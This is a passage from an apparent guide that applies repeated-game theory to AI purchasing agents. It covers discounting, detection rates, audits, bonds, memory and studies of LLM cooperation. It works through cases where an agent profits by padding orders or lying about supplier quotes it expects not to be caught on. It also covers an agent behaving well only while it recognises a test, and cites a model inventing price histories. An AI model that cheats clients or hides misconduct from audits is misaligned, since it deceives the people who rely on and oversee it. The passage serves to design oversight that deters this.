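Which ending matters depends on the agent's goal. If the goal covers only the current session, the last round is the end of that session, even if the same client returns the next morning. If the goal is the total payoff over a contract, the last round is the end of the contract, as it is the end of the year in Vending-Bench.

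An agent may also expect its developer to replace it with a newer model before the contract runs out. Suppose the chance that it survives each week is 0.9, its patience is 0.95, and it values only what it earns itself. Then

δ = 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855

The factor δ/(1 − δ) falls from 19 at δ = 0.95 to about 5.9. In the running example, honesty is still clearly better, since cheating gains 1 and loses 5.9. But the result changes for the holiday order, which the agent could pad by $200 at the risk of losing $30 a week in later income. That future loss was worth $570 at δ = 0.95 but is now worth only about $177, so padding the order is profitable.

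The result changes again if the agent cares about its successors. An agent that values its successor's earnings as much as its own has δ = 0.95 again, because replacement no longer ends anything it values. If it instead halves the weight it gives to earnings with each replacement, its δ is 0.95 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9025, the future loss is worth about $278, and padding the order no longer pays. Both figures assume that the owner holds the new model responsible for what the old one did. If the owner gives every new model a fresh start, the deterrent is gone, however much the agent cares about its successors.

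If the cafés' agent pursues its firm's income, its own replacement makes no difference, because the firm will outlast any model it uses. But an instruction to maximise income doesn't specify which months count, and the agent may take it to cover only the current task.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes estimates of their "time horizons", which measure capability rather than δ. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model could finish a week-long project without a mistake and still give no weight to whether the client comes back.

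### How language models respond to the ending

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which language models played each other and simple programmed strategies such as tit for tat. Before every move, they told the model how likely the match was to end after that round. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, which again puts the threshold at 1/2. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

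| Chance that the match ends | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's cooperation collapsed in the 75% condition, as the theory predicts, and nearly all of its sampled explanations there mentioned how soon the match might end. GPT-4o mini never defected first. In one explanation, it wrote that the match had a 75% chance of ending but that cooperating could build trust in case the game went on. Its cooperation hurt it because successful players multiplied from one phase of the tournament to the next. Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16 of the 24 players, while GPT-4o mini died out.

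Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, used models that have long since been surpassed, and changed the mix of opponents during the tournament. Still, the gap between Gemini and GPT-4o mini is too wide to be due to chance. A client would have been right to rely on the threat of lost business with Gemini, at least in the longer matches. GPT-4o mini's cooperation in the 75% condition did not depend on future rounds, so the client could not have made it more or less safe by changing the length of the contract.

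Hiding the ending seems to keep cooperation high. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had seven models play a 15-round prisoner's dilemma in which they exchanged messages. The models saw the current round number but had no hint of how many rounds would follow. They cooperated in 94.5% of their valid moves in the first two rounds and in 89.5% in rounds 11 to 15, with no collapse at the end.

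The first version of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's paper contained two errors, which they later corrected. It measured the models' cooperation against backward induction, which does not apply to players who have not been told when the game ends. It also showed cooperation falling to 76%, mainly because one model, Kimi K2, often ran out of room for its answer and the software recorded the empty reply as a defection. The experiment does not show how these models would have behaved if they had been told in advance which round was the last, which is the case that should worry the café owner.

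A model may also leave future rounds out of its reasoning even when it can see that there will be many. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models, including three reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. One of the reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, often calculated the expected payoff of a single round. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 3p in this game and defecting yields 4p + 1, so the model chose to defect. The arithmetic is correct for a game played once, but the match had 30 rounds.

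Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best choice for a single round may not give the highest total over the whole game. They measured how much more often the model cooperated with a generous opponent than with an exploitative one. For Qwen3-8B, this difference rose from 0.53 to 0.80, mainly because it kept cooperating with the generous opponent. The same sentence did not help Llama-3.1-8B, a model without step-by-step reasoning.

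Groups of five agents also played matches of ten rounds. People in such matches typically cooperate and then defect near the end, but the models' cooperation broke down in less regular ways, with some early defections and some switching back and forth. The reminder delayed the reasoning model's first defection. Instructing two of the five agents to keep cooperating also delayed it, and led the uninstructed reasoning models to cooperate more.

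The reminder changed neither the payoffs nor the number of rounds. If one sentence can make a model take the future into account, its effective δ depends partly on who writes its prompt. The owner may be able to raise δ easily, but a supplier's message stressing a quick profit might lower it just as easily. Larger models may be less sensitive to wording than these, and the owner can test this by giving the agent the same choice under several wordings.

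### Repetition without a real future

AI agents have a possible route to cooperation that people lack, because a computer can run a copy of an agent to see what it would do. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that such simulation can entirely replace future dealings.

Suppose the buyer's and the supplier's agents will trade only once. Before they choose whether to cooperate, a device shows them a simulation of their own meeting. If they see only one simulation, they still defect, because after watching it they know that they are real and that nothing comes afterwards.

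In the recursive version, the simulated agents also watch a simulation before they choose, the agents in that simulation watch another, and so on. At each step there is a small chance that the device doesn't start a further simulation, which keeps the chain from running forever. The agents in the deepest simulation choose first, and each pair above sees all the choices made below it before making its own. Only the real pair's choices earn a payoff, and no agent can tell whether it belongs to that pair.

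Suppose the chance of refusal is 5% and both agents play grim trigger, cooperating unless they have seen a defection in a simulation below. An agent that has seen only cooperation has a 5% chance of being real. If it is real, it gains 1 by defecting. If it is simulated, the agents above see the defection and also defect, so the real agent gets 1 instead of 2. On average, defecting changes its payoff by 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.9, so it cooperates.

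The chance of a further simulation acts as the discount factor, and the threshold is again 1/2. Kovarik and colleagues prove that any set of strategies gives the players the same expected payoffs under recursive joint simulation as in an endlessly repeated game with that discount factor. The folk theorem therefore applies here too, and it allows the same unwelcome outcomes. For example, one agent could demand to exploit the other whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect joint simulation to do more good than harm in practice, because both sides must agree to use it and would agree only if they expected to gain.

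A known ending is also a problem if the agents can run only a fixed number of simulations. A pair that has watched all of them knows that it is real rather than simulated. The game is then equivalent to one with a fixed last round, and cooperation breaks down in the prisoner's dilemma.

The harder requirement is that an agent can't tell a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues consider this achievable in simple settings. In their example, two donors each give a trusted third party a program that reads a list of numbers and returns the amount to donate. The list is the program's only information. If the programs could access the donors' online bank accounts, the third party would also need convincing copies of the banking systems. The cafés' agent reads live prices, supplier emails and delivery records, and a single mismatched detail would be enough to reveal a simulation.

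## Check how likely a defection is to be detected

So far the owner has noticed every overcharge at once. In practice the owner learns the real price only if a supplier mentions it or a bookkeeper checks the invoice. Suppose the owner discovers an overcharge with probability q, and one that slips through never comes to light. The agent gains T − R for certain but loses the future business only with probability q, so honesty is at least as good when

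T − R ≤ qδ(R − P)/(1 − δ)

In the running example this becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). At δ = 0.95, cheating pays once q falls below about 5.3%.

| Chance of detection | Lowest δ that deters | Value of cheating every week at δ = 0.95 (honesty is worth 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 22 |
| 50% | 0.667 | 23.8 |
| 10% | 0.909 | 33.8 |
| 5.3% | 0.95 | 40 |
| 1% | 0.990 | 53.6 |

A detection rate of 5.3% is enough only because the temptation is small. To find the rate needed for any other temptation, the owner can divide the gain from cheating by the future loss. Padding the holiday order gains $200 and puts $570 at risk, so the owner would have to catch it at least 35% of the time.

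### Lies the client cannot verify

The agent also chooses how to cheat, so the relevant q is the one for the lie it is most likely to get away with. Suppose it reports that it asked five suppliers for quotes and took the cheapest, when it asked only one. The invoice is genuine, so checking it doesn't expose the lie. That leaves q at zero, and no discount factor can then deter the agent from lying.

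The owner can sometimes make such a claim checkable, for instance by having suppliers send their quotes to the owner directly. Comparing the bills with what similar cafés pay gives weaker evidence, but it may still raise q above zero. If neither is possible, the owner shouldn't rely on the claim. Andon Labs, which runs the Vending-Bench simulation, could identify the price histories that Claude Opus 5.5 made up, but a supplier that receives only the agent's email has much less evidence to judge them by.

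The owner can estimate q by planting errors. If the owner slips 20 inflated invoices into the files and the bookkeeper finds 12, the estimate is 60%, although with so few invoices the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The estimate is probably too high for a capable agent, which would avoid the kinds of error that bookkeepers usually find.

### What false alarms cost

Invoices can look wrong when the agent has done nothing wrong, because a supplier misprinted a price or the cost of milk jumped overnight. Suppose such accidents lead the owner to dismiss an honest agent, for good, with a 2% chance each week. The relationship is then worth V to the agent, where

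V = 2 + 0.95 × (0.98V + 0.02 × 20)

The 20 is the value of earning 1 a week after dismissal. Solving the equation gives V ≈ 34.5, compared with 40 without false alarms. If nothing else ended the contract, an honest agent would have about a 65% chance of losing it to a false alarm within a year.

False alarms also weaken the deterrent. The agent now loses 14.5 points if it is dismissed, instead of 20, and because it can be dismissed even when it is honest, only the extra risk from cheating deters it. To deter cheating, the chance of dismissal in a week when the agent cheats has to be at least 9.3%, up from 5.3%.

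More patience does not solve this. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lectures 5—6* that when signals are noisy, the average payoff under grim trigger falls towards the mutual defection payoff as δ approaches 1. A false alarm eventually triggers endless punishment, and a very patient player cares mostly about the payoffs during that punishment.

His remedy is a more tolerant grim trigger, in which each alarm ends cooperation only with some probability, decided by a random draw that both players can see. If alarms occur in 2% of honest weeks and 50% of dishonest ones, about a one-in-nine chance of dismissal after each alarm is enough to deter cheating, and the relationship is worth 39.2 to an honest agent.

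If f is the chance of an alarm in an honest week and d the chance in a dishonest one, the best average payoff under this scheme is

R − (T − R) × f/(d − f)

The discount factor δ doesn't appear in the formula. Once δ is high enough for the scheme to work, a more patient agent can be deterred with fewer dismissals but loses more from each one, and the two effects cancel. The average payoff depends on how well the alarm separates cheating from honesty. In an example from *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a good signal appears 90% of the time when both players cooperate and 80% when one defects. If cooperation is worth 2 and mutual defection 0, the formula gives an average payoff of 1, so false alarms eliminate half the benefit of cooperating.

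### Punishing when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies the same problem in cartels. The firms in a cartel agree to produce less to keep the price high, but they can see only the market price, not each other's output. The price drops if a member secretly overproduces, but also if demand is weak. In the paper's model, the firms start a price war whenever the price falls below a set level, and later resume cooperating.

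If the threat of a price war works, no firm overproduces, so weak demand causes every price war, and the firms know it. They have to fight anyway, because if they excused low prices, overproducing would go unpunished. Likewise, even if the café owner is sure that the threat of dismissal keeps the agent honest, the owner must sometimes dismiss it over an alarm that is almost certainly false.

Finding the best scheme by comparing whole strategies would be very hard, since each strategy has to cover every possible sequence of signals. *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti, 1990) uses promised payoffs instead. In the tolerant scheme above, the owner in effect promises the agent a future worth 39.2 after a clean week and 37.0 after an alarm. This week's payoff and the discounted promises must add up to the 39.2 that the agent was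 promised, and the agent must not be able to get more by cheating. Both conditions hold here, since the agent gets 39.2 whether or not it cheats.

The players must be able to keep each promise in the same way. Pearce and colleagues call a set of payoffs self-generating if the players can deliver every payoff in it using only promises from the same set. Every payoff in such a set is an equilibrium payoff. To find all the equilibrium payoffs, one starts with the set of all feasible payoffs, removes those that the players cannot deliver using promises from the current set, and repeats this until there are none left to remove.

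They also proved that the best equilibria can often use only extreme promises, which they call the "bang-bang" property. For example, the owner delivers the 37.0 through a lottery between ending the relationship, worth 20, and continuing as if nothing had happened, worth 39.2.

### Telling who cheated

When the owner dismisses the agent, both sides lose. They could avoid most of that loss if the signal pointed to the likely culprit, because the culprit could then compensate the other side and the relationship could go on.

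*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) uses this idea to prove a folk theorem. Sufficiently patient players can sustain essentially the same payoffs as when they see every action, provided that both see the same signals and the signals meet an identifiability condition, which requires that no deviation by one player changes the signals' probabilities in exactly the same way as a deviation by the other.

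Suppose customers complain that the coffee tastes stale. The supplier's agent may have shipped old beans, or the buyer's agent may have ordered a cheaper grade and kept the difference. If both kinds of cheating raise complaints equally, complaints can't be used to decide which side owes compensation. Making the supplier pay for them would discourage it from shipping old beans but reward the buyer's agent for causing complaints. Only a threat that hurts both agents will deter both, and carrying it out after a false alarm wastes value, as before.

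According to Wolitzky, telling apart two players with two actions each requires at least three possible signals, so a single pass-or-fail result is not enough. Giving each agent a separate test provides enough signals. Suppose each agent fails its test 2% of the time when honest and 50% of the time when it cheats. The owner can then make an agent that fails pay the other 1/0.48, or about 2.1 points, so that cheating raises an agent's expected payment by exactly the 1 point it gains. When both agents are honest, the payments cancel out on average and both keep their full 2 points a week, provided that refusing to pay ends the cooperation.

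The condition doesn't have to hold while the players cooperate. *Folk theorems by FLM (1994)* (2010), an economist's note on the theorem, explains that the two players only need to be distinguishable under some other combination of actions, which they can use occasionally. Cavounidis and colleagues give an example in which players who sometimes defect on purpose make the signals more informative and end up slightly better off. But the scheme works only if everyone knows δ precisely, because their partners' later responses must compensate them exactly.

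The theorem asks only that the signals differ, since for sufficiently patient players even a tiny difference is enough. For a given δ, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, give a limit that no strategy can beat:

gain from deviating ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of the player's payoff)

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the signals. For an alarm, it equals (d − f)²/(f(1 − f)). If cheating raises the chance of an alarm only from f = 2% to d = 3%, detectability is about 0.005. In the running example at δ = 0.95, the limit then means an agent could cooperate in at most about 22% of weeks (weighted by δ) in any equilibrium. An owner with such a poor signal should improve it before adjusting the punishment.

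### Agents that act thousands of times a day

Faster play helps cooperation when everyone sees every action, because punishment comes sooner, but it can hurt cooperation when signals are noisy. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes that are equivalent under perfect monitoring: a lower interest rate, shorter rounds and faster reporting. Under imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always helps cooperation, but shorter rounds and faster reporting make it harder when the interest rate is already low.

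A short round contains little evidence. Suppose an agent pads each order by $1, while ordinary price changes move the cost of an order by about $10 either way. The owner can learn almost nothing from one order, and an owner who judges each order separately must either ignore the padding or react to many false alarms. Over 1,000 orders, the padding adds up to $1,000, while the ordinary changes partly cancel and typically add up to only about $316.

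How much cooperation survives depends on how news arrives. In one case from Wolitzky's lecture, alarms arrive suddenly and cheating makes them more frequent. With one alarm a year under honesty and five under cheating, the best average payoff approaches 1.75 out of 2 as rounds get shorter, so most of the benefit of cooperating remains. But if the only news is good news, such as an unprompted compliment from a supplier, no cooperation survives in very short rounds when both players must always act alike. Most rounds bring no news even when an agent is honest, so silence is no reason to punish, and punishing an agent after good news would reward cheating.

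*Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) proves a stronger result for two firms that sell the same product. The firms cannot collude if they continuously receive noisy information that depends only on their total output, and can react to it quickly. This holds even if a glance at a chart of past prices would show whether they were colluding, and even if they can pay each other.

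The companies that fixed the price of lysine, an amino acid, first agreed on a target price, but when the price fell they could not tell who was responsible. They then had a trade association collect each company's output every month, and a company that had sold more than its share had to buy from those that had sold less. This slowed their reactions, identified the cheat and replaced price wars with compensation. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo found that being able to react quickly no longer helped people collude in a laboratory market when prices were noisy.

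The impossibility result is a serious problem for two fast agents that judge each other by a shared figure, such as the number of customer complaints, but it does not apply to an owner who can trace each invoice to one agent. In both cases it makes sense to judge behaviour over long periods and to withhold interim results from the agents, because an agent that learns halfway through the month that its figures look safe can cheat for the rest of it.

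### When the two sides see different things

The discussion since the price wars has assumed public monitoring, in which both sides see the same signals. Under private monitoring, each side sees its own signals. For example, the buyer's agent inspects a delivery, and the supplier's agent doesn't learn the result. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, includes trade in goods of uncertain quality among the applications and explains that these games are much harder to analyse because the players share so little information.

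Jehiel and Samuelson (2023) explain in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* why grim trigger fails here, however accurate the inspections are. Suppose both agents are meant to follow grim trigger, and the first inspection finds bad goods. If the buyer's agent believes that the supplier's agent is following the strategy, it must conclude that the goods were fine and the inspection was wrong. The supplier's agent expects trade to continue, so retaliating would start a pointless conflict. The buyer's agent therefore ignores the result. But then the supplier's agent can safely ship bad goods in the first week, so grim trigger is not an equilibrium.

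Theorists have found several ways around this. In one, each player defects from the start with some probability, so a bad signal is evidence about the partner. Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved that the folk theorem holds for almost all two-player games of this kind if there are enough possible signals, even when the players cannot talk to each other.

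These solutions are fragile. Cavounidis and colleagues show that if the private signals are independent, the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma that works for every sufficiently high δ is to defect in every round. Nobody knows an AI agent's δ exactly, so it is safer to make the information public, for example by having an independent inspector send the same report to both sides.

### Audits

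Audits raise q directly. If the owner audits a random share of weeks and an audit finds 80% of overcharges, auditing 6.6% of weeks brings q to the required 5.3%. The padded holiday order requires a q of 35%, so the owner must audit about 44% of such orders. Auditing large orders often and small ones rarely is therefore cheaper than auditing everything at the same rate.

The agent must not be able to predict the audits, because q is zero in any week it knows will not be audited. Auditing completed orders also helps, since an agent that recognises a live test may behave well only while the test lasts.

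Audits also have to keep pace with the number of agents. A bookkeeper who checks one randomly chosen agent a week, and never misses an overcharge, can deter up to 19 agents like the one in the running example. With a twentieth, q drops to 5% and cheating pays for all of them. A platform that doubles its number of agents without adding auditors can therefore lead previously honest agents to cheat. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) proves more generally that cooperation fails if the information available per player becomes very small relative to the discount rate, 1 − δ. If it is somewhat larger than that rate, random audits in which every player is equally likely to be checked can sustain a folk theorem. The 2026 version shows that the result about cooperation failing also holds when independent noise affects the information about each player.

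### Bonds

If the owner cannot raise q, a larger penalty can make up for it. Suppose the agent's firm deposits a bond of B, which it forfeits at once if the owner catches the agent cheating. The condition becomes

T − R ≤ q × (B + δ(R − P)/(1 − δ))

In the running example at δ = 0.95, the lost business is worth 19. If the chance of detection, q, is 1%, the agent stays honest if 0.01 × (B + 19) is at least 1, so the bond, B, must be at least 81 units. Deterring an overcharge worth 1 unit therefore takes a bond of about 40 weeks of honest earnings. Raising q to 2% would cut the bond to 31, and above 5.3% the owner needs no bond. For the holiday order, a 1% chance of detection would require a bond of $19,430 from a firm that earns $50 a week from the cafés.

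The larger the bond, the more an honest agent loses in a false alarm. If it forfeited 81 units because of a false alarm in one week out of 200, it would lose an average of 0.4 points a week, out of the 1 point a week it gains by working for the cafés. False alarms also narrow the difference between what honest and dishonest agents can expect to forfeit, so the bond would have to be even larger. Beyond some point, an honest firm would do better to turn down the work.

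A bond can also give the owner a reason to accuse the agent falsely. An owner who keeps the forfeited bond gains 81 units, while the whole relationship is worth only 20 units more to the owner than doing the ordering alone. Paying the forfeited money to a charity removes this incentive, but then the owner gets no compensation when the agent really has cheated. Alternatively, a third party can hold the bond and release it only on evidence that both sides can examine. An owner can stop using an agent on suspicion alone, but this arrangement requires proof, so a bond is of little use against lies that the owner suspects but cannot prove.

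## Check what is remembered and by whom

The threat of lost business deters an agent only if whoever would punish it remembers the offence, and if the agent expects this. Catching an overcharge doesn't help if the owner has forgotten it by the next order. The agent's own memory matters less. Many AI agents start each session with no memory of the last one, but the threat can still deter them if they are told in their instructions that the owner keeps a record.

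If the owner remembers an offence for n weeks, the agent loses at most n weeks of business, so the earlier results for short punishments apply. In the running example at δ = 0.95, the owner has to remember for at least two weeks to make defection unprofitable. For the padded holiday order, which gains the firm $200 and then costs it $30 a week, the owner has to remember for at least nine weeks, because eight weeks of lost business are worth only about $192 to the firm and nine weeks about $211.

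### How little memory the theory requires

Agents need to remember only the previous week to play grim trigger. Each agent cooperates if both cooperated last week and defects otherwise. After a single defection, both defect every week from then on. The threshold for δ is still 1/2.

Mailath and Olszewski (2008), in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, explain how two players can know when to end a punishment while remembering only the last few rounds, provided that the record of a round always shows whether one player alone departed from the plan. In a simple version for the running example, each agent defects if exactly one agent defected in either of the last two weeks, and otherwise cooperates. If the supplier's agent cheats in week 1, both agents defect in weeks 2 and 3, then cooperate in week 4 because the cheating is now more than two weeks old. If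 one of them cooperates in week 3 to end the punishment early, the other is the only agent to defect that week, so the punishment starts again.

*Repeated games with one-memory* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2009) proves that one round of memory is enough for the folk theorem if players have a wide enough choice of actions. Mailath and Olszewski explain that the players can then encode the whole history in a single action. For instance, an agent could use the cents in a quoted price to show how many weeks of punishment remain. AI agents that trade by message can state this openly in every order. With two players, the result also requires that they have a punishment in common. Barlo and colleagues also give examples of games in which one round of memory cannot sustain every equilibrium payoff. *Bounded memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2016) shows that a longer but finite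 memory is enough for any number of sufficiently patient players.

Finite memory can also support cooperation when signals are noisy. Harold Cole and Narayana Kocherlakota found examples in which it could not, but Hörner and Olszewski (2009) trace that failure to an extra restriction on the strategies in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem?* In their construction, the players divide time into blocks and use the end of each block to signal which payoffs they should receive in the next. Mailath and Olszewski point out two drawbacks. The memory must get longer as δ rises, and the players must be indifferent between several signals, so the plan depends on the exact error rates.

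Short memories cause more trouble when the agreed conduct is complicated. Mailath and Olszewski consider two players who take turns defecting on each other. A week in which only one player defects is then normal, so it is no longer a sign that someone broke the agreement. With a three-week memory, a player can cut a punishment short by acting as though the turns had already resumed, because the last three weeks then look the same as a real restart. They solve this by fixing certain rounds in advance as announcement rounds, in which the players' actions show whether the cycle or the punishment comes next. The agents could use the first order of each month for this.

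An agent can keep a summary instead of a long history. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) distinguishes finite recall, in which a player sees only the last few rounds, from finite memory, in which it keeps track of a limited number of states. A player with finite memory can respond to something that happened arbitrarily long ago. For example, an agent that sees only its last 50 messages has finite recall, but if it also keeps a note that a supplier owes it a refund, it can act on that debt years later. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (2010) proves that a folk theorem still holds for two players as the cost of memory approaches zero.

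A player can do worse if its memory is shorter than the other players'. Mailath and Olszewski note that players with long memories can coordinate in ways that a player with a short memory cannot detect, and so push it below its usual minmax payoff. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* shows that the extent of this coordination is at most proportional to the ratio of their memory to that of the player they are punishing. Such coordination requires at least two players against a third, such as two suppliers' agents with full logs facing a buyer's agent that sees only recent orders. A short memory is less of a handicap against a single partner, and a player that remembers only one round can even extort a larger share.

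### One mistake under five rules

Agents also defect by accident. Suppose the buyer's and the supplier's agents have been cooperating, and in week 1 the supplier's agent ships the wrong goods by mistake. The table shows what follows if both agents use the same rule and make no further mistakes. C stands for cooperating and D for defecting, with the buyer's action listed first.

| Rule | Weeks 1 to 5 | Combined loss, without discounting | Deters deliberate cheating at δ = 0.95 |
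|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | CD, DD, DD, DD, DD | 1, then 2 a week forever | Yes |
| Tit for tat | CD, DC, CD, DC, CD | 1 a week forever | Yes |
| Generous tit for tat | CD, then alternating until one agent forgives | 3 on average | Yes |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CD, DD, CC, CC, CC | 3 | No |
| Two-week rule above | CD, DD, DD, CC, CC | 5 | Yes |

Under tit for tat, each agent keeps retaliating for the other's last retaliation. A player using generous tit for tat instead forgives some defections at random, in this example one in three. If the buyer's agent forgives in week 2, cooperation resumes. If it retaliates, the supplier's agent faces the same choice in week 3. On average, the agents retaliate twice before one of them forgives.

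Strategies that sometimes forgive cheating make it profitable if they forgive too often. Tit for tat deters cheating when 2δ ≥ 1. If a strategy forgives with probability g, the condition becomes 2δ(1 − g) ≥ 1, so at δ = 0.95, g can be at most 47%. Even below that limit, the threat to retaliate is no more believable than under tit for tat.

Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player repeats its last action if it earned 2 or 3 and switches if it earned 0 or 1. After the mistake, the buyer's agent has earned 0, so it switches to defecting, while the supplier's agent has earned 3, so it defects again. Both then earn 1, so both switch, and cooperation resumes in week 3. But one week of punishment is too short to deter cheating with these payoffs, though it could be enough with Osborne's.

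*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) reports the tit-for-tat problem in a small model, Gemma-3-12B. Copies of the model played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas in which random errors reversed 10% of their intended actions. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its partner. The two then retaliated out of step, and by round 20 both had given up on cooperation. Among agents with no special instructions, allowing messages raised the chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 0.09 to 0.22.

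Messages also let deceivers make excuses. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. In a four-player game about maintaining a shared resource, a deceiver among three well-meaning agents earned 7.13 points a round with messages and 3.76 without. Before forgiving an overcharge, a client should therefore want something that costs the agent money, such as a refund, and not just an apology.

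### When old offences drop off the record

A record that covers only recent dealings lets every offender regain trust, including one that plans to offend again. Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, study a market in which one long-lived seller meets a series of customers, each of whom sees only the last few periods. The customers know the seller is an opportunist, yet they gradually trust it again as its record improves. This can be rational, because a seller that is still rebuilding its record has a reason to behave well for now. The growing trust benefits these informed customers but harms less informed ones who come later.

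The holiday order shows how this cycle could work. Suppose the firm loses $30 a week for as long as a padded order stays on the record. If entries disappear after eight weeks, the agent can pad the order every December, take a loss worth $192, and still make a small profit, with its good standing restored by spring. If entries last nine weeks, the same plan is unprofitable. Entries should therefore last long enough to make even the largest temptation unprofitable, since the agent can behave perfectly until that temptation arises.

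A longer record can make an offence easier to overlook if clients see only an average score. One offence lowers a ten-week score by ten percentage points but a hundred-week score by only one. Listing serious offences separately avoids this problem.

### Longer histories can reduce cooperation

More history can also make AI agents less cooperative. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play repeated games while seeing only the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. Two or three copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. The researchers prompted the models to maximise their long-run total and told them that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another.

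They played four games. The prisoner's dilemma had the running example's payoffs multiplied by 100. In the trust game, both players chose at the same time. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claimed an amount from 2 to 5, and the lower claimant gained a bonus at the other's expense. In the public goods game, three players decided whether to contribute to a shared pool. The threshold formula gives at most 0.625 for these games, so steady cooperation was an equilibrium in all of them with a 99% chance of continuing.

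Cooperation fell with longer history in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or more in the other ten. The table gives the cooperation rates for some of them.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
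| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4% | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2% | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 5.3% | 98.0% | 90.2% | 98.3% |

The low cooperation rates without history fit the theory, since agents cannot reward or punish behavior they cannot see. The theory does not explain why cooperation then fell as histories grew longer. GPT-OSS-20B's collapse in the prisoner's dilemma was unusual, because five of the seven models cooperated almost perfectly in that game whenever they had any history. In the trust game, cooperation fell in six of the seven models, though the count of 18 includes some small declines. Mistral-7B's cooperation in that game fell only from 37.8% with two rounds of history to 34.8% with 80.

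Liu and colleagues think this happens because a defection and the retaliation for it stay visible to the models for many rounds, and the models come to treat them as a fixed pattern. They tested this explanation in three ways.

The first test kept the trust-game history at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, and GPT-OSS-20B's from 3.4% to 36.3%, so prompt length was not the main problem. But the test doesn't show that the models misread their real histories. Defecting against a partner that has defected for 70 rounds is usually sensible, and the problem is that neither copy tried for long enough to restart cooperation.

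In the second test, Mistral-7B received extra training on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game and from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, which was not part of the training. However, 98% of the examples selected for a forward-looking style ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. It also played only copies of itself, and another agent could easily exploit a model that always cooperates.

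In the third test, the models answered without first writing out their reasoning, which often reduced the decline. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the trust game without explicit reasoning and in 6.9% of rounds with it. But switching reasoning off is not a reliable remedy, because Gemma-3-12B's cooperation in the public goods game fell from 53% with reasoning to 0% without it.

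Liu and colleagues also mixed agents with different memory lengths. When one GPT-OSS-20B agent with two rounds of history played the public goods game with two agents that had 80 rounds, it cooperated 37.7% of the time and the others 5.0%. In the same mixture, Llama-4-Scout agents cooperated about 90% of the time regardless of memory length.

These are small open models, all much weaker than the best current agents, and they mostly met copies of themselves. Some averages are also uncertain because each setting had only three runs. The results are a good reason to test how an agent responds to a long history, but they don't show that a more capable agent will respond badly.

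### Erasing and trimming an agent's memory

Even a few rounds of history can reduce cooperation in some settings. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash on a virtual plane, where they played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and could move away from them. Cooperation averaged 90% when the agents had no history, 26% with one round and 8% with three. The agents without history could still see and react to what each neighbour was currently doing. The drop also depended on the personality scores given in each agent's prompt, and cooperation mostly persisted without them.

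If a bad history causes defection, deleting it might restore trust. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using four models in 20-round games. At round 14 they erased the opponent's defections from the history or cut the history to the last three or seven rounds. Cooperation fell by 4 to 7 percentage points after every change, and by about 5 when they left the history intact. The opponent was a program that always defected, so the agents soon saw it defect again and were right to keep defecting. The experiment therefore can't show whether deleting old defections would help two agents that both want to cooperate.

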